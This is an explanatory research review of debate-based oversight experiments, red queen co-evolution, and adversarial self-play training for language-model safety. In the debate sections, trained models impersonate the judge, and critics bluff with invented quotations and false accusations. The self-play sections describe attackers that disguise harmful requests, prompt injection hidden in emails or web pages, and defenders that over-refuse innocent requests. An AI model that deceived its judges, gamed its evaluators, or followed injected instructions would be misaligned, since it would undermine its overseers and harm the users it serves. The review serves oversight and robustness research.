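The stronger Qwen pair, whose judge appeared to check almost everything, had the largest drop. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of debate's benefit came from judges accepting what a better-informed critic said without checking it, even though they were instructed to verify the solution themselves. The figures can't settle this, because critics are more likely to be wrong about hard questions, and a judge would do worse on those anyway. A fair test would be to give the judge the same questions without a critic and see whether it still failed.

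Judges who read the rebuttals did neither measurably better nor worse than judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement. In the paper's successful pairs, verdicts with and without the rebuttals matched 94% to 99% of the time. In the programming tests, a second consultant in place of the critic did not help, so the benefit came from the critic's assessment of the answer and not simply from using more computation.

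Julian Michael, who had worked on the 2024 training study, objected that this isn't adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help built around it. He argued that the critic didn't have to oppose the generator, and that research on overseeing untrustworthy systems needs to test opponents that might mislead. He also questioned the main score, macro-F1, because a judge that guesses at random can raise it by splitting its verdicts more evenly between yes and no.

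Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate was collaborative. They want to train models in both their proposed version and a zero-sum one. In theirs, the two models would compete for reward when they disagreed, earn nothing when they agreed on a correct assessment, and both lose points when they were both wrong. They also accepted that the score could be distorted, but found that the gains remained on a measure that gives random guessing a score of zero. Michael's first objection still limits what we can conclude from the experiment. The critics had no reward to gain by deceiving the judges, so the experiment never tested the judges' trust in them.

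### People as judges

Most of these studies use a weak model in place of a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge, with 507 people across five experiments. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, before and after reading an exchange. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words.

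Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two groups began at different levels, so the nine-point difference between their final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's benefit than the 16-point rise. With several people's votes combined and confident votes given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

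The AI judges' results varied widely. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison with people is less direct than the paper's title suggests, because the AI judges knew much more about these topics beforehand and the better ones had little room to improve. When the researchers told half the AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by about ten points and GPT-4o by seven, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. A weak model is therefore a poor predictor of how a person will judge a debate, even if both start with the same accuracy.

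### A debate that models failed to learn

Prover-estimator debate, in which one system assigns probabilities to claims and the other bets that they are wrong, has had a less encouraging first trial. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train it on QuALITY's reading questions. They mostly used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards.

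The estimator's training signal was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% with no clear trend, and the prover's reward stayed mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one had only 120 rounds of training, which took four days.

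A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version shows where the process broke down. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half. The larger language models that checked the final claims gave noisy verdicts, so the prover's reward often depended little on the quality of its argument.

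Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what this kind of training can find, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't rule that out, however, because none of their models could do the basic job of dividing up a claim. They also report that the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator, but their measurements show that the main prover barely changed during training. They say the results don't refute the theory. The debates were too shallow to contain the buried flaws that prover-estimator debate is meant to handle, so the experiment didn't test whether it can handle them.

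### Letting the two sides change their minds

Some researchers think the contest itself is the problem, because it rewards persuasion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a cooperative alternative. Two models that disagree look for the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

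The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions for which two models had given different answers and exactly one was right.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge working alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never interact | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and tests. Debate did about as well as choosing one of the two answers at random, and worse than giving the judge two independent opinions.

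But the judge contributed very little to the cooperative result. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in all but two of 607. Always taking the stronger model's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than cooperation did. Cooperation scored about three points higher than the stronger model in one pair and about eight points lower in the other.

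A judge who accepts nearly every agreement cannot catch two models that agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap, and it caused most of the method's failures. They also assume both models are honestly trying to help. They say debate is equally vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they didn't test one, so their experiment can't show which method would do better against it. The method's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With the same two models and stronger judges, debate did about three points better.

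### Does the critic need training?

Debate training is expensive, and much of its difficulty comes from training the critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes a way to estimate the benefit of debate training without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored every possible debate. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question.

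Selection takes the place of training. The researchers calculate what would happen if a player drew n options at random, with repeats allowed, and kept the one that scored best with the judge. In a pool of N options ranked from worst (1) to best (N), the chance of ending up with the option at rank r is

(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 options, the chance of finding the best one is 2% with a single draw and about 18% with ten. Raising n, the number of draws, for the generator or the critic therefore shows what happens when that player's output is selected more strongly for the judge's approval.

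On programming problems judged without a critic, a generator optimized more strongly for the judge's approval won more often but gave fewer correct answers. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the best critiques then made almost no further difference, on these problems or on the visual puzzles and formal proofs the researchers also tested. A fixed critic with good instructions seemed to be enough.

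The DeepMind team concluded nearly the opposite. In its preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, which the team took as evidence that generator and critic must train together. The two methods put different pressure on the judge. Arcadia Alignment's method can only choose, question by question, among arguments the model already writes. A generator in training can discover a new trick and use it across questions, as DeepMind's did when it impersonated the judge, and a frozen critic cannot learn to respond. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit of its method, and its main tests covered only 28 questions.

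The DeepMind team rewarded one critic for correctly stating whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When the reward depended on the judge reaching the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. It could often tell whether a solution was right but had difficulty convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent.

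### Why the results differ

The gap in ability between judge and debaters explains part of the disagreement. A judge that classifies answers as well as the critic gains nothing from the critic's help. This would explain why debate, consultancy and training on true answers gave similar results when Wells and colleagues used a judge as strong as the debaters. A judge that is far too weak can't check the arguments. Debate seems most useful between these extremes, where the judge could not have found the error alone but can confirm it once someone points it out.

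A very weak judge may still reach accurate verdicts if the debate runs longer. The DeepMind team prevented its judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and accusing the generator of misreading the question. When the generator was allowed to reply, accuracy returned almost to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge.

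That result may also explain why rebuttals didn't help in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Their critics had never trained against the judge and gained nothing by bluffing, so a rebuttal had few false accusations to correct. A test without training can only show whether debate helps before the players have learned what works on the judge.

Whether debate helps the judge also depends on the task. Debaters with a hidden text can show the judge a relevant passage, while those debating mathematics have to explain why a step is wrong. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, rebuttals helped with programming and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs, where giving the generator more time to think worked better. The trained debates that improved accuracy on problems the judge could see were all about mathematics with a single final answer. No experiment has yet shown such an improvement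 for research plans or policy advice, where a persuasive mistake would be harder to recognise.

Finally, the outcome depends on what the rules allow. DeepMind's critic became useful only after the researchers limited its length. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics for objections that the generator can show to be spurious, and having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither has the last word. The judges in the DeepMind and Wells experiments stayed fixed throughout training, so any weakness the players discovered was still there in the next round. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, which reports experiments with a simpler image-guessing game, recommends training the judge as well, on exactly the quantity that the debate should produce.

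## What is a red queen dynamic, and does it lead to progress?

If a developer retrained the judge of a debate after every round, the debaters would adapt to each new judge, creating a red queen dynamic. Biologists and computer scientists have studied such dynamics for decades and found that constant change doesn't guarantee improvement.

### Why older groups seemed no safer from extinction

Van Valen proposed the red queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a puzzle in the fossil record. If natural selection keeps improving a group of animals, older groups should be less likely to go extinct than newer ones. Van Valen compared how long 25,000 groups had lasted and concluded that a group's age did not affect its chance of extinction.

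Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives one of his examples. Of 180 families of brachiopods (shellfish that look rather like clams) that survived for at least 10 million years, only four lasted more than 250 million. In between, roughly the same share of the remaining families died out in each period. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, writes this pattern as

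N(t) = N₀ × e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of groups at the start, N(t) is the number left after a time t, and λ is the constant risk of extinction. The brachiopod figures give a λ of about 0.016 per million years, so the number of surviving families halved about every 44 million years. The risk differed from one kind of animal to another, but within each kind an old family was as likely to disappear as a young one.

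Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also evolving. If foxes and the hares they hunt both become 10% faster, the foxes catch about as many hares as before, and any fox that has not become faster goes hungry. *Reining in the Red Queen* (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013) summarises the idea as continuous adaptation by every species in a community, which prevents any of them from gaining a long-term advantage.

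The Red Queen hypothesis is named after a scene in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871) in which Alice and the Red Queen run as fast as they can but remain under the same tree.

The comparison is slightly misleading, because the foxes and hares are faster than their ancestors. Only their standing relative to each other has stayed the same. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), an Occam's Typewriter blog post about Van Valen's paper, points out that the hypothesis does not deny progress.

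Biologists still disagree about the hypothesis. Digital Atlas of Ancient Life argues that extinction rates have varied enormously, especially in mass extinctions, and that one species rarely drives another to extinction. On this view, changes in climate and geography matter more than competition. Recent evidence also casts doubt on whether extinction risk is constant. University of Zurich's *Young Shark Species More Vulnerable to Extinction* describes a 2025 study of about 1,500 species of sharks and rays over 145 million years, which found that species that had existed for about four million years were more likely to die out than those that had existed for 20 million. Solé is more favourable to Van Valen and describes a possible compromise in which competition dominates over short periods and the physical environment over long ones.

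Computer scientists could study this question in simulations without waiting for biologists to settle it. They could decide how the competitors affected each other, and then see whether the competition produced anything useful.

### Tests that evolve along with the solutions

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) used competition to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. To sort three numbers, for example, you can compare the first two and swap them if they are in the wrong order, then do the same with the last two, then with the first two again. A network with fewer comparisons takes less computation to run. For 16 numbers, the best design known in 1962 needed 65 comparisons, and by 1969 researchers had reduced this to 60.

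Hillis first simulated evolution without competition. His program scored each of 65,536 networks by how many lists of numbers it sorted correctly. The better half supplied the next generation, with some random changes and some mixing of parts. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network still needed 65 comparisons.

Hillis found two causes. The population tended to settle on a fairly good design that had to get worse before it could improve. Most of the test lists had also become too easy to show which networks were better, because almost every surviving network sorted them correctly.

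He therefore let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list its opposing network failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, the parasites that exploited it multiplied, and the networks had to change. These runs were faster and consistently better, and the best network needed 61 comparisons.

This was still one more comparison than the best human design used, and Hillis had given the networks a head start by supplying the 32 comparisons that most good designs begin with. But the experiment showed that an adapting opponent could find useful tests that nobody had thought to write.

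Hillis also had a reliable way to measure success. A network that correctly sorts every possible list of sixteen 0s and 1s will also sort any other list of sixteen numbers, and there are only 65,536 lists to check. The evolving tests guided the search, while this fixed, complete set of lists could show whether a network worked. Few tasks that people want AI systems to do have such a test.

### What a steady win rate conceals

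Where there is no fixed test, matches against old opponents can show changes in ability that don't appear in the win rate between current opponents. Suppose the company with the payment software retrains its writer and its reviewer every month, and the reviewer wins half of their contests all year. The table shows three possible explanations, with the change in ability measured in Elo points.

| Change over the year | Latest reviewer against latest writer | Latest reviewer against first writer |
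|---|---|---|
| Both gained 200 points | 50% | 76% |
| Neither changed | 50% | 50% |
| Both lost 200 points | 50% | 24% |

The second column is the same in every row, so the company needs to keep a copy of the first writer. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed a test of this kind in 1995, while evolving simulated creatures that chased and fled from each other. At the end of a run, they took the best individual from each generation and matched it against the best opponents from all earlier generations. If a population is making steady progress, its later members beat more and more of these old opponents. If old strategies keep returning, the results form bands, because an individual may beat opponents from 20 generations ago but lose to those from 40 generations ago.

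Biologists have run a similar test on water fleas and a bacterium that infects them, which Solé cites as evidence for red queen dynamics. The biologists revived dormant fleas and bacteria from different layers of mud at the bottom of a pond. The bacteria were best at infecting fleas from their own time and did worse against both earlier and later ones. They had kept adapting to the current fleas without becoming better at infecting fleas in general.

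Progress here can be local, historical or global. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress means doing better against past ones as well, and global progress means doing better against opponents the player has never met. A company that wants to rely on its code reviewer needs global progress, because next year's faults may not resemble any that the reviewer trained on.

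In 1997, Dario Floreano and Stefano Nolfi looked for lasting progress with two small wheeled robots, a predator and its prey. The predator could see at a distance, while the prey could sense only nearby objects but could move twice as fast. They evolved a population of control programs for each robot, rewarding predators for catching the prey and prey for escaping. They then held a "master tournament", in which each generation's champion faced the opposing champions from every generation.

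When one population's scores rose, the other's fell, and the last champions were not reliably the best. Each side had often adapted to what the other was doing at the time. For example, some predators stopped chasing the faster prey and backed up against a wall, where they waited for the prey to run into them. This works against prey that rush around the arena, but not against prey that stay still. In later experiments, Nolfi and Floreano found that the robots kept abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies.

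Other researchers' experiments with competing populations have often ended the same way. In a later comparison of four methods for evolving competitors, only one produced global progress.

### Cycling, disengagement and over-specialisation

In 2001, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack reproduced the main failures with games so simple that each player was one or more numbers. The games contained no complicated behaviour, so the failures had to come from the competition itself.

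Cycling means that old strategies return because each new strategy beats the one before it. In one of Watson and Pollack's games, each player has several skills, and a contest depends only on the skill in which the two players' scores are closest. If the first champion has scores of 2 and 4, a player with 4 and 5 beats it, because their second scores are closer and 5 is more than 4. A player with 1 and 6 then beats the second champion, again on the second skill. But the first champion beats the third, because their first scores are closer and 2 is more than 1. After three changes of champion, the population is back where it started, even though each new champion beat the previous one.

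Disengagement means that one side wins so heavily that neither side can learn. In the simplest game, each player is a row of 100 digits, each 0 or 1, and the player with more 1s wins. Suppose everyone in the first population has about 80 ones and everyone in the second has about 60. The first population wins every contest, so all the players within each population get the same score, and selection can't favour the better ones. Without selection, random changes make the winners worse, because changing a random digit in a row with 80 ones replaces a 1 with a 0 four times out of five.

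The DeepMind critic that won almost every debate caused this kind of failure until the researchers limited the length of its critiques. For evolving tests, researchers have tried a scoring rule that gives the highest score to tests that defeat most solutions but not all. In one version, a test earns 1 point for defeating three-quarters of the solutions and 0.89 for defeating every one. Experiments with sorting networks suggest that scoring tests this way can help.

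Over-specialisation means adapting so closely to the current opponent that performance against others suffers. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, the contest depends on the skill in which the players differ most. A player with scores of 10 and 2 beats an opponent with 2 and 8, because the gap in the first skill is larger. The first player therefore has no reason to improve its second skill. When it then meets an opponent with 9 and 9, the second skill decides the contest and it loses badly. Similarly, a code reviewer whose writer made only rounding errors for a few months might become excellent at checking arithmetic but forget how to spot a security hole.

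Sevan Ficici and Pollack had described another possibility in 1998, a "mediocre stable state" in which the players settle into fairly even results without forcing each other to improve. This can be harder to notice than disengagement, because successful training also produces even results. Ficici and Pollack argued that learning through competition depends on opponents that are neither too easy nor too hard, and that competition alone does not ensure a supply of them.

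### The mathematics of going round in circles

Cycling can happen even when each player always makes a small change that improves its own position. Suppose one player controls a number x and wants to make the product xy as low as possible, while the other controls y and wants to make it as high as possible. The only equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone.

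Each player works out which direction would help, given the other's current number, and takes a small step that way. If y is positive, for example, the first player can lower the product by reducing x. With a step size of 0.1, and both players moving at the same time, the rules are

new x = x − 0.1y

new y = y + 0.1x

The pair (x, y) starts at (1, 0) and moves to (1, 0.1) after the first step and (0.99, 0.2) after the second. The table shows its values over 100 steps.

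| Steps | x | y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

After 63 steps, the pair has gone all the way round the equilibrium and is further away than when it started. The reason appears when we square the two new numbers and add them:

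(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01 × (x² + y²)

The terms containing xy cancel, so every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01, wherever the players are. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of √(1.01¹⁰⁰), or about 1.64. Each player responds to the other's current position, but both move at the same time. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but do not bring the players closer to the equilibrium.

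The average position is much closer to the equilibrium, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel out. Averaged over the 100 steps, x is about −0.08 and y is about 0.24, which is only 0.26 from the equilibrium. A longer run needs smaller steps, or the growing spiral eventually moves the average away from the equilibrium too. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the final position is again about 1.65 times as far from the equilibrium as the start, but the average is within 0.03 of it.

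A developer usually can't combine two language models by averaging their parameters, since the result may not work at all. A practical substitute is to keep old versions and choose one at random for each task. An opponent then has to adapt to the whole collection rather than just the latest version.

Training against past opponents uses the same idea. Suppose each player in the invented game between a writer and a critic from the start of this report always chooses the best reply to the other's last move. They repeat a cycle of four moves, and in one of them the writer cuts a corner while the critic skims. The critic therefore misses a cut corner in 25% of changes, compared with 16% at the equilibrium.

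Now suppose each player responds to the other's whole record. The critic inspects whenever the writer has cut corners more than one time in five so far, and skims whenever the rate is lower. The writer responds to the critic's record similarly. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices, the rates in these records approach an equilibrium. Each player may still repeat the same move many times in a row, but a brief change of habit by one no longer makes the other abandon everything it has learned.

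Keeping past opponents has drawbacks. Each new player needs more contests, and some of the old opponents may no longer help it improve. In some experiments, players that evolved against a collection of past champions progressed more steadily but then lost to players that had evolved without one. Players can over-specialise even when they train against a collection of past opponents, by becoming good at beating that particular collection.

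### Programs that fight over a computer's memory

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), the Sakana project run with MIT, tested these ideas by having a language model write programs that try to crash each other. The programs play Core War, a game from 1984. They share a memory that typically has 8,000 cells, and the computer runs one instruction from each program in turn. Any program can overwrite any cell, including those that hold an opponent's code. A program can therefore plant an invalid instruction in an opponent's path, and the opponent crashes if it tries to run that instruction. Human players have written programs that bomb the memory, copy themselves or search for enemies.

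At every moment of a battle, the programs still running share a fixed number of points. If two programs compete for 2 points in total and one crashes the other halfway through, the survivor earns 1.5 points and its opponent earns 0.5. A program therefore gains both by surviving and by eliminating its rivals.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write new programs and modify existing ones. Larger models did not do significantly better in early trials. To keep the search from getting stuck on one design, the researchers grouped programs by how much memory they used and how many processes they ran in parallel, and kept the best program in each group. When they removed the groups, so that all candidates competed for a single place, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

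They first evolved programs against fixed opponents, with a separate search for each of 294 human-written programs. Of these human-written programs, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved program. But each search produced a specialist in beating one opponent, and an individual evolved program won or drew against only 27.9% of the human-written programs on average.

The researchers then ran the red queen version 96 times, each time starting from a different human program. In each round, the model evolved a new program to do well against the champions of earlier rounds. To check for global progress, the researchers matched the champions against 317 human programs that had not been used as training opponents. On average, the share that a champion beat or drew with rose from round to round. One example program in the paper beat 80% of the human programs and drew with another 4%.

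The researchers also varied how many past champions each new program had to face. They counted cycles, in which one program beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Facing up to ten past champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of cycles by 77%. Yet results against the human programs improved over the rounds even when each new program faced only the latest champion. Training can therefore make real progress even when it produces cycles.

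Programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each program's behaviour by its scores against all the human programs, and these scores became more similar over the rounds, although the code did not. The programs had found different ways of doing much the same thing, as birds and bats evolved different kinds of wing. The convergence was weak and showed up only when the researchers combined many runs. They estimated that complete convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

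Within a single run, the programs' behaviour also changed less and less, partly because of the method. Each new champion joins a growing set of old ones, so it has less effect on what the next program faces. The old champions also never change, which makes this contest simpler than one in which a writer and a reviewer both keep learning. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting many programs evolve at the same time.

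The experiment gives better evidence of progress than the robots did because the researchers, like Hillis, did not have to judge the competitors only by their results against each other. The 317 human programs provided an outside test. A similar test of a code reviewer would need a large and varied set of realistic faults that nobody had used to train the reviewer.

### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

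The board game Go provides the best-known example of progress through self-play. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself, without studying human games. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. KataGo, a later program that anyone can download, also learned mainly through self-play and became stronger than any human player.

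In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for strategies that KataGo had never faced. They stopped KataGo from learning and trained an attacking program against it. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough time to play at a superhuman level.

Amateurs could beat the attacker at Go. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, and then slowly surround the ring. A careful human player would notice the danger, but KataGo usually did not detect it until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the strategy and used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

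KataGo can beat any amateur, an amateur can beat the attacker, and the attacker can beat KataGo. KataGo had made enormous progress as measured by ordinary games, and most of it was real. But self-play had rarely tested its weakness against rings, because two copies with the same weakness have no reason to build a ring as a trap. KataGo's high Elo rating did not reveal the weakness either, because it came from games against opponents that did not use the strategy.

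KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested this repair and two others: repeated rounds of training between an attacker and a defender, and a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs worked against known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring strategy. The repaired programs seem to have learned to handle particular examples of the trap but not to recognise it in general.

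## Can a model and its checker be trained to improve together?

KataGo's developers could fix only weaknesses someone had already found. Several AI safety teams try to find weaknesses sooner by training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker writes requests meant to get harmful answers from the defender, which has to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. Other researchers let the evaluator improve alongside the system it scores.

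### One model as attacker and defender

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single language model to play both roles. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a request that is plainly harmful or plainly innocent. It rewrites a harmful request to look acceptable, or an innocent one to look suspicious.
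2. The defender reads the rewritten request and answers it. Both roles can reason in private first, and neither sees the other's reasoning.
3. A separate model, the scorer, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. These labels set the rewards, and the training algorithm updates the shared model on the results of both roles.

A defender that met only harmful requests could win by refusing everything, so half of the original requests are harmless. The main reward has one part for harm and another for refusing correctly. If the harm part is worth two points and the refusal part one, the defender scores as follows, and the attacker scores the opposite.

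| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 3 |
| Harmful | Replies harmlessly without refusing | 1 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −3 |
| Innocent | Helps | 3 |
| Innocent | Refuses | 1 |
| Innocent | Gives a harmful answer | −1 |

Smaller rewards keep both roles to the required format and discourage the attacker from turning a harmful request into an innocent one, or the reverse.

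Liu and colleagues trained five models this way. The next table compares three versions of the largest, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One version was trained only as a defender, on a fixed set of requests.

| Test | Original model | Fixed requests | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildJailbreak) | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests (WildGuardTest) | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
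| Harmful answers to disguised requests (DAN) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Answers to innocent requests that look suspicious | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play did better on two of the three sets of harmful requests but made the model slightly more likely to refuse innocent ones. Training for both versions also included ordinary conversation. Without it, self-play cut the WildJailbreak figure further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%.

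Training both roles also kept the attacks varied. When the defender stayed fixed, 86% of the attacker's requests relied on the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist whatever the attacker used most.

### A guarantee with conditions

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. Suppose one request got a harmful answer. The attacker could send that request every time, and at an equilibrium its strategy must already score at least as well as that, so the defender's average score would be negative. But a defender that refuses everything never scores below zero, so the defender would gain by switching to refusal, and the game could not have been at an equilibrium.

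The proof works only if harm counts for more than refusal. If the two counted equally, a harmful answer to an innocent request would score zero, the same as refusing it, and the contradiction would disappear.

Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training will reach one. Training can instead cycle or disengage, as in the simpler contests that computer scientists studied earlier.

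The attacker in the proof can send any request, but a trained attacker sends only what it has learned to write. If it never finds a request that would work, training won't push either role to change, and the weakness stays. Using one model for both roles makes this more likely, because the attacker may not produce the attacks that the defender would miss. KataGo's self-play left its weakness in place for much the same reason.

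The results fit this concern. Every attack in training was a single message, and by the end the defender responded harmlessly to almost all of its own attacker's challenges. But an outside attack system that works over several messages still succeeded in 66% of cases against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76% before training.

"Safe" in the theorem also means only that the scorer rates the answer as safe. If the scorer rates dangerous advice as harmless, training neither penalizes the defender for giving it nor rewards the attacker for asking for it. Liu and colleagues tested whether their model had only learned to get high ratings from one scorer. Training with a different scorer worked slightly better, and the model also improved on tests that used other judges or fixed labels. The gains therefore do not depend on one particular scorer, but these checks could not reveal a harm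 that all the scorers missed.

An equilibrium can itself be harmful. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) gives the example of a cartel, in which customers pay too much but no company gains by lowering its prices alone. Opposed rewards are meant to prevent such collusion. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) uses a zero-sum game in which one model again plays both roles, and an outside AI judge rates each answer from 1 (a refusal or a safe alternative) to 5 (full compliance with a forbidden request).

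### More opponents and a changing scorer

Much of the later work is designed to keep the contest varied and evenly matched. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in planned stages. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deducts points from the attacker when an attack resembles earlier successful ones, and rewards it for succeeding against several different models.

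The largest published experiment comes from OpenAI. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. They focused on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker earned reward only if it succeeded within set limits, for example by changing a single email. The defender earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

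When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one early run with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one defender did not always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to each one.

They also matched attackers and defenders from different points in a training run, as Floreano and Nolfi had done with their robots. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This is better evidence of progress than the robot experiments provided, because the attacker was not just forgetting old skills as it learned new ones.

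OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to help train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of a 2025 attack competition, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against the new model. None of the human-written attacks from the original competition worked against it, after the researchers corrected one grading mistake. The researchers also left GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire types of task out of training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

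GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, though it could try out its attacks on GPT-5.6 during the test. In Go, new attackers trained against the repaired programs broke every repair, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved" and plan to keep training stronger attackers and defenders. This training protects mainly against malicious input from outside and does not address an agent that misbehaves for its own reasons.

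Tan and colleagues also trained the scorer, updating the attacker, the defender and the scorer in turn. The defender loses a point for an unsafe answer, earns nothing for a plain refusal, and gains a point for an answer that is both safe and useful. After ten rounds, the share of attacks that worked on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on one public test and from 13.9% to 4.4% on another. The model's scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed.

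The scorer learned from labels that other AI models had chosen by majority vote, so any mistake shared by most of them would enter its training data. Its accuracy rose on a test set of 3,000 answers, but Tan and colleagues had included only answers on which two automatic labelling methods agreed. Experts checked the set, but it still left out the disputed answers, where a scorer's judgement matters most. A changing scorer needs a test that does not depend on agreement between other models.

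### Replacing the evaluator in steps

The Red Queen Gödel Machine provides such a test. Its name combines Van Valen's hypothesis with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is useful. Practical versions replace the proof with testing. They edit an AI agent's code and instructions, but not the underlying language model, and build on the edited agents that score well.

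Such a search can stall when the evaluator never changes. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, researcher Alex Iacob describes the test as a ceiling on how far such an agent can improve. In one of the team's experiments with a fixed AI reviewer, a paper-writing agent improved until the reviewer accepted all 75 of its papers. After that, the search could no longer use the reviewer to identify which changes were improvements.

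Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator evolve too, but only at set times:

1. At the start of a phase, the system freezes the current evaluator, so every agent faces the same standard.
2. During the phase, an AI agent edits earlier versions of the code, and the system tests the results. Some edits improve the workers, such as a coder, and others produce challengers to the evaluator.
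3. At the end of the phase, the system compares the evaluator and its challengers on an anchor. The best scorer takes over, and the current evaluator keeps its place in a tie.
4. If a challenger wins, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves and any scores from other sources, such as software tests.

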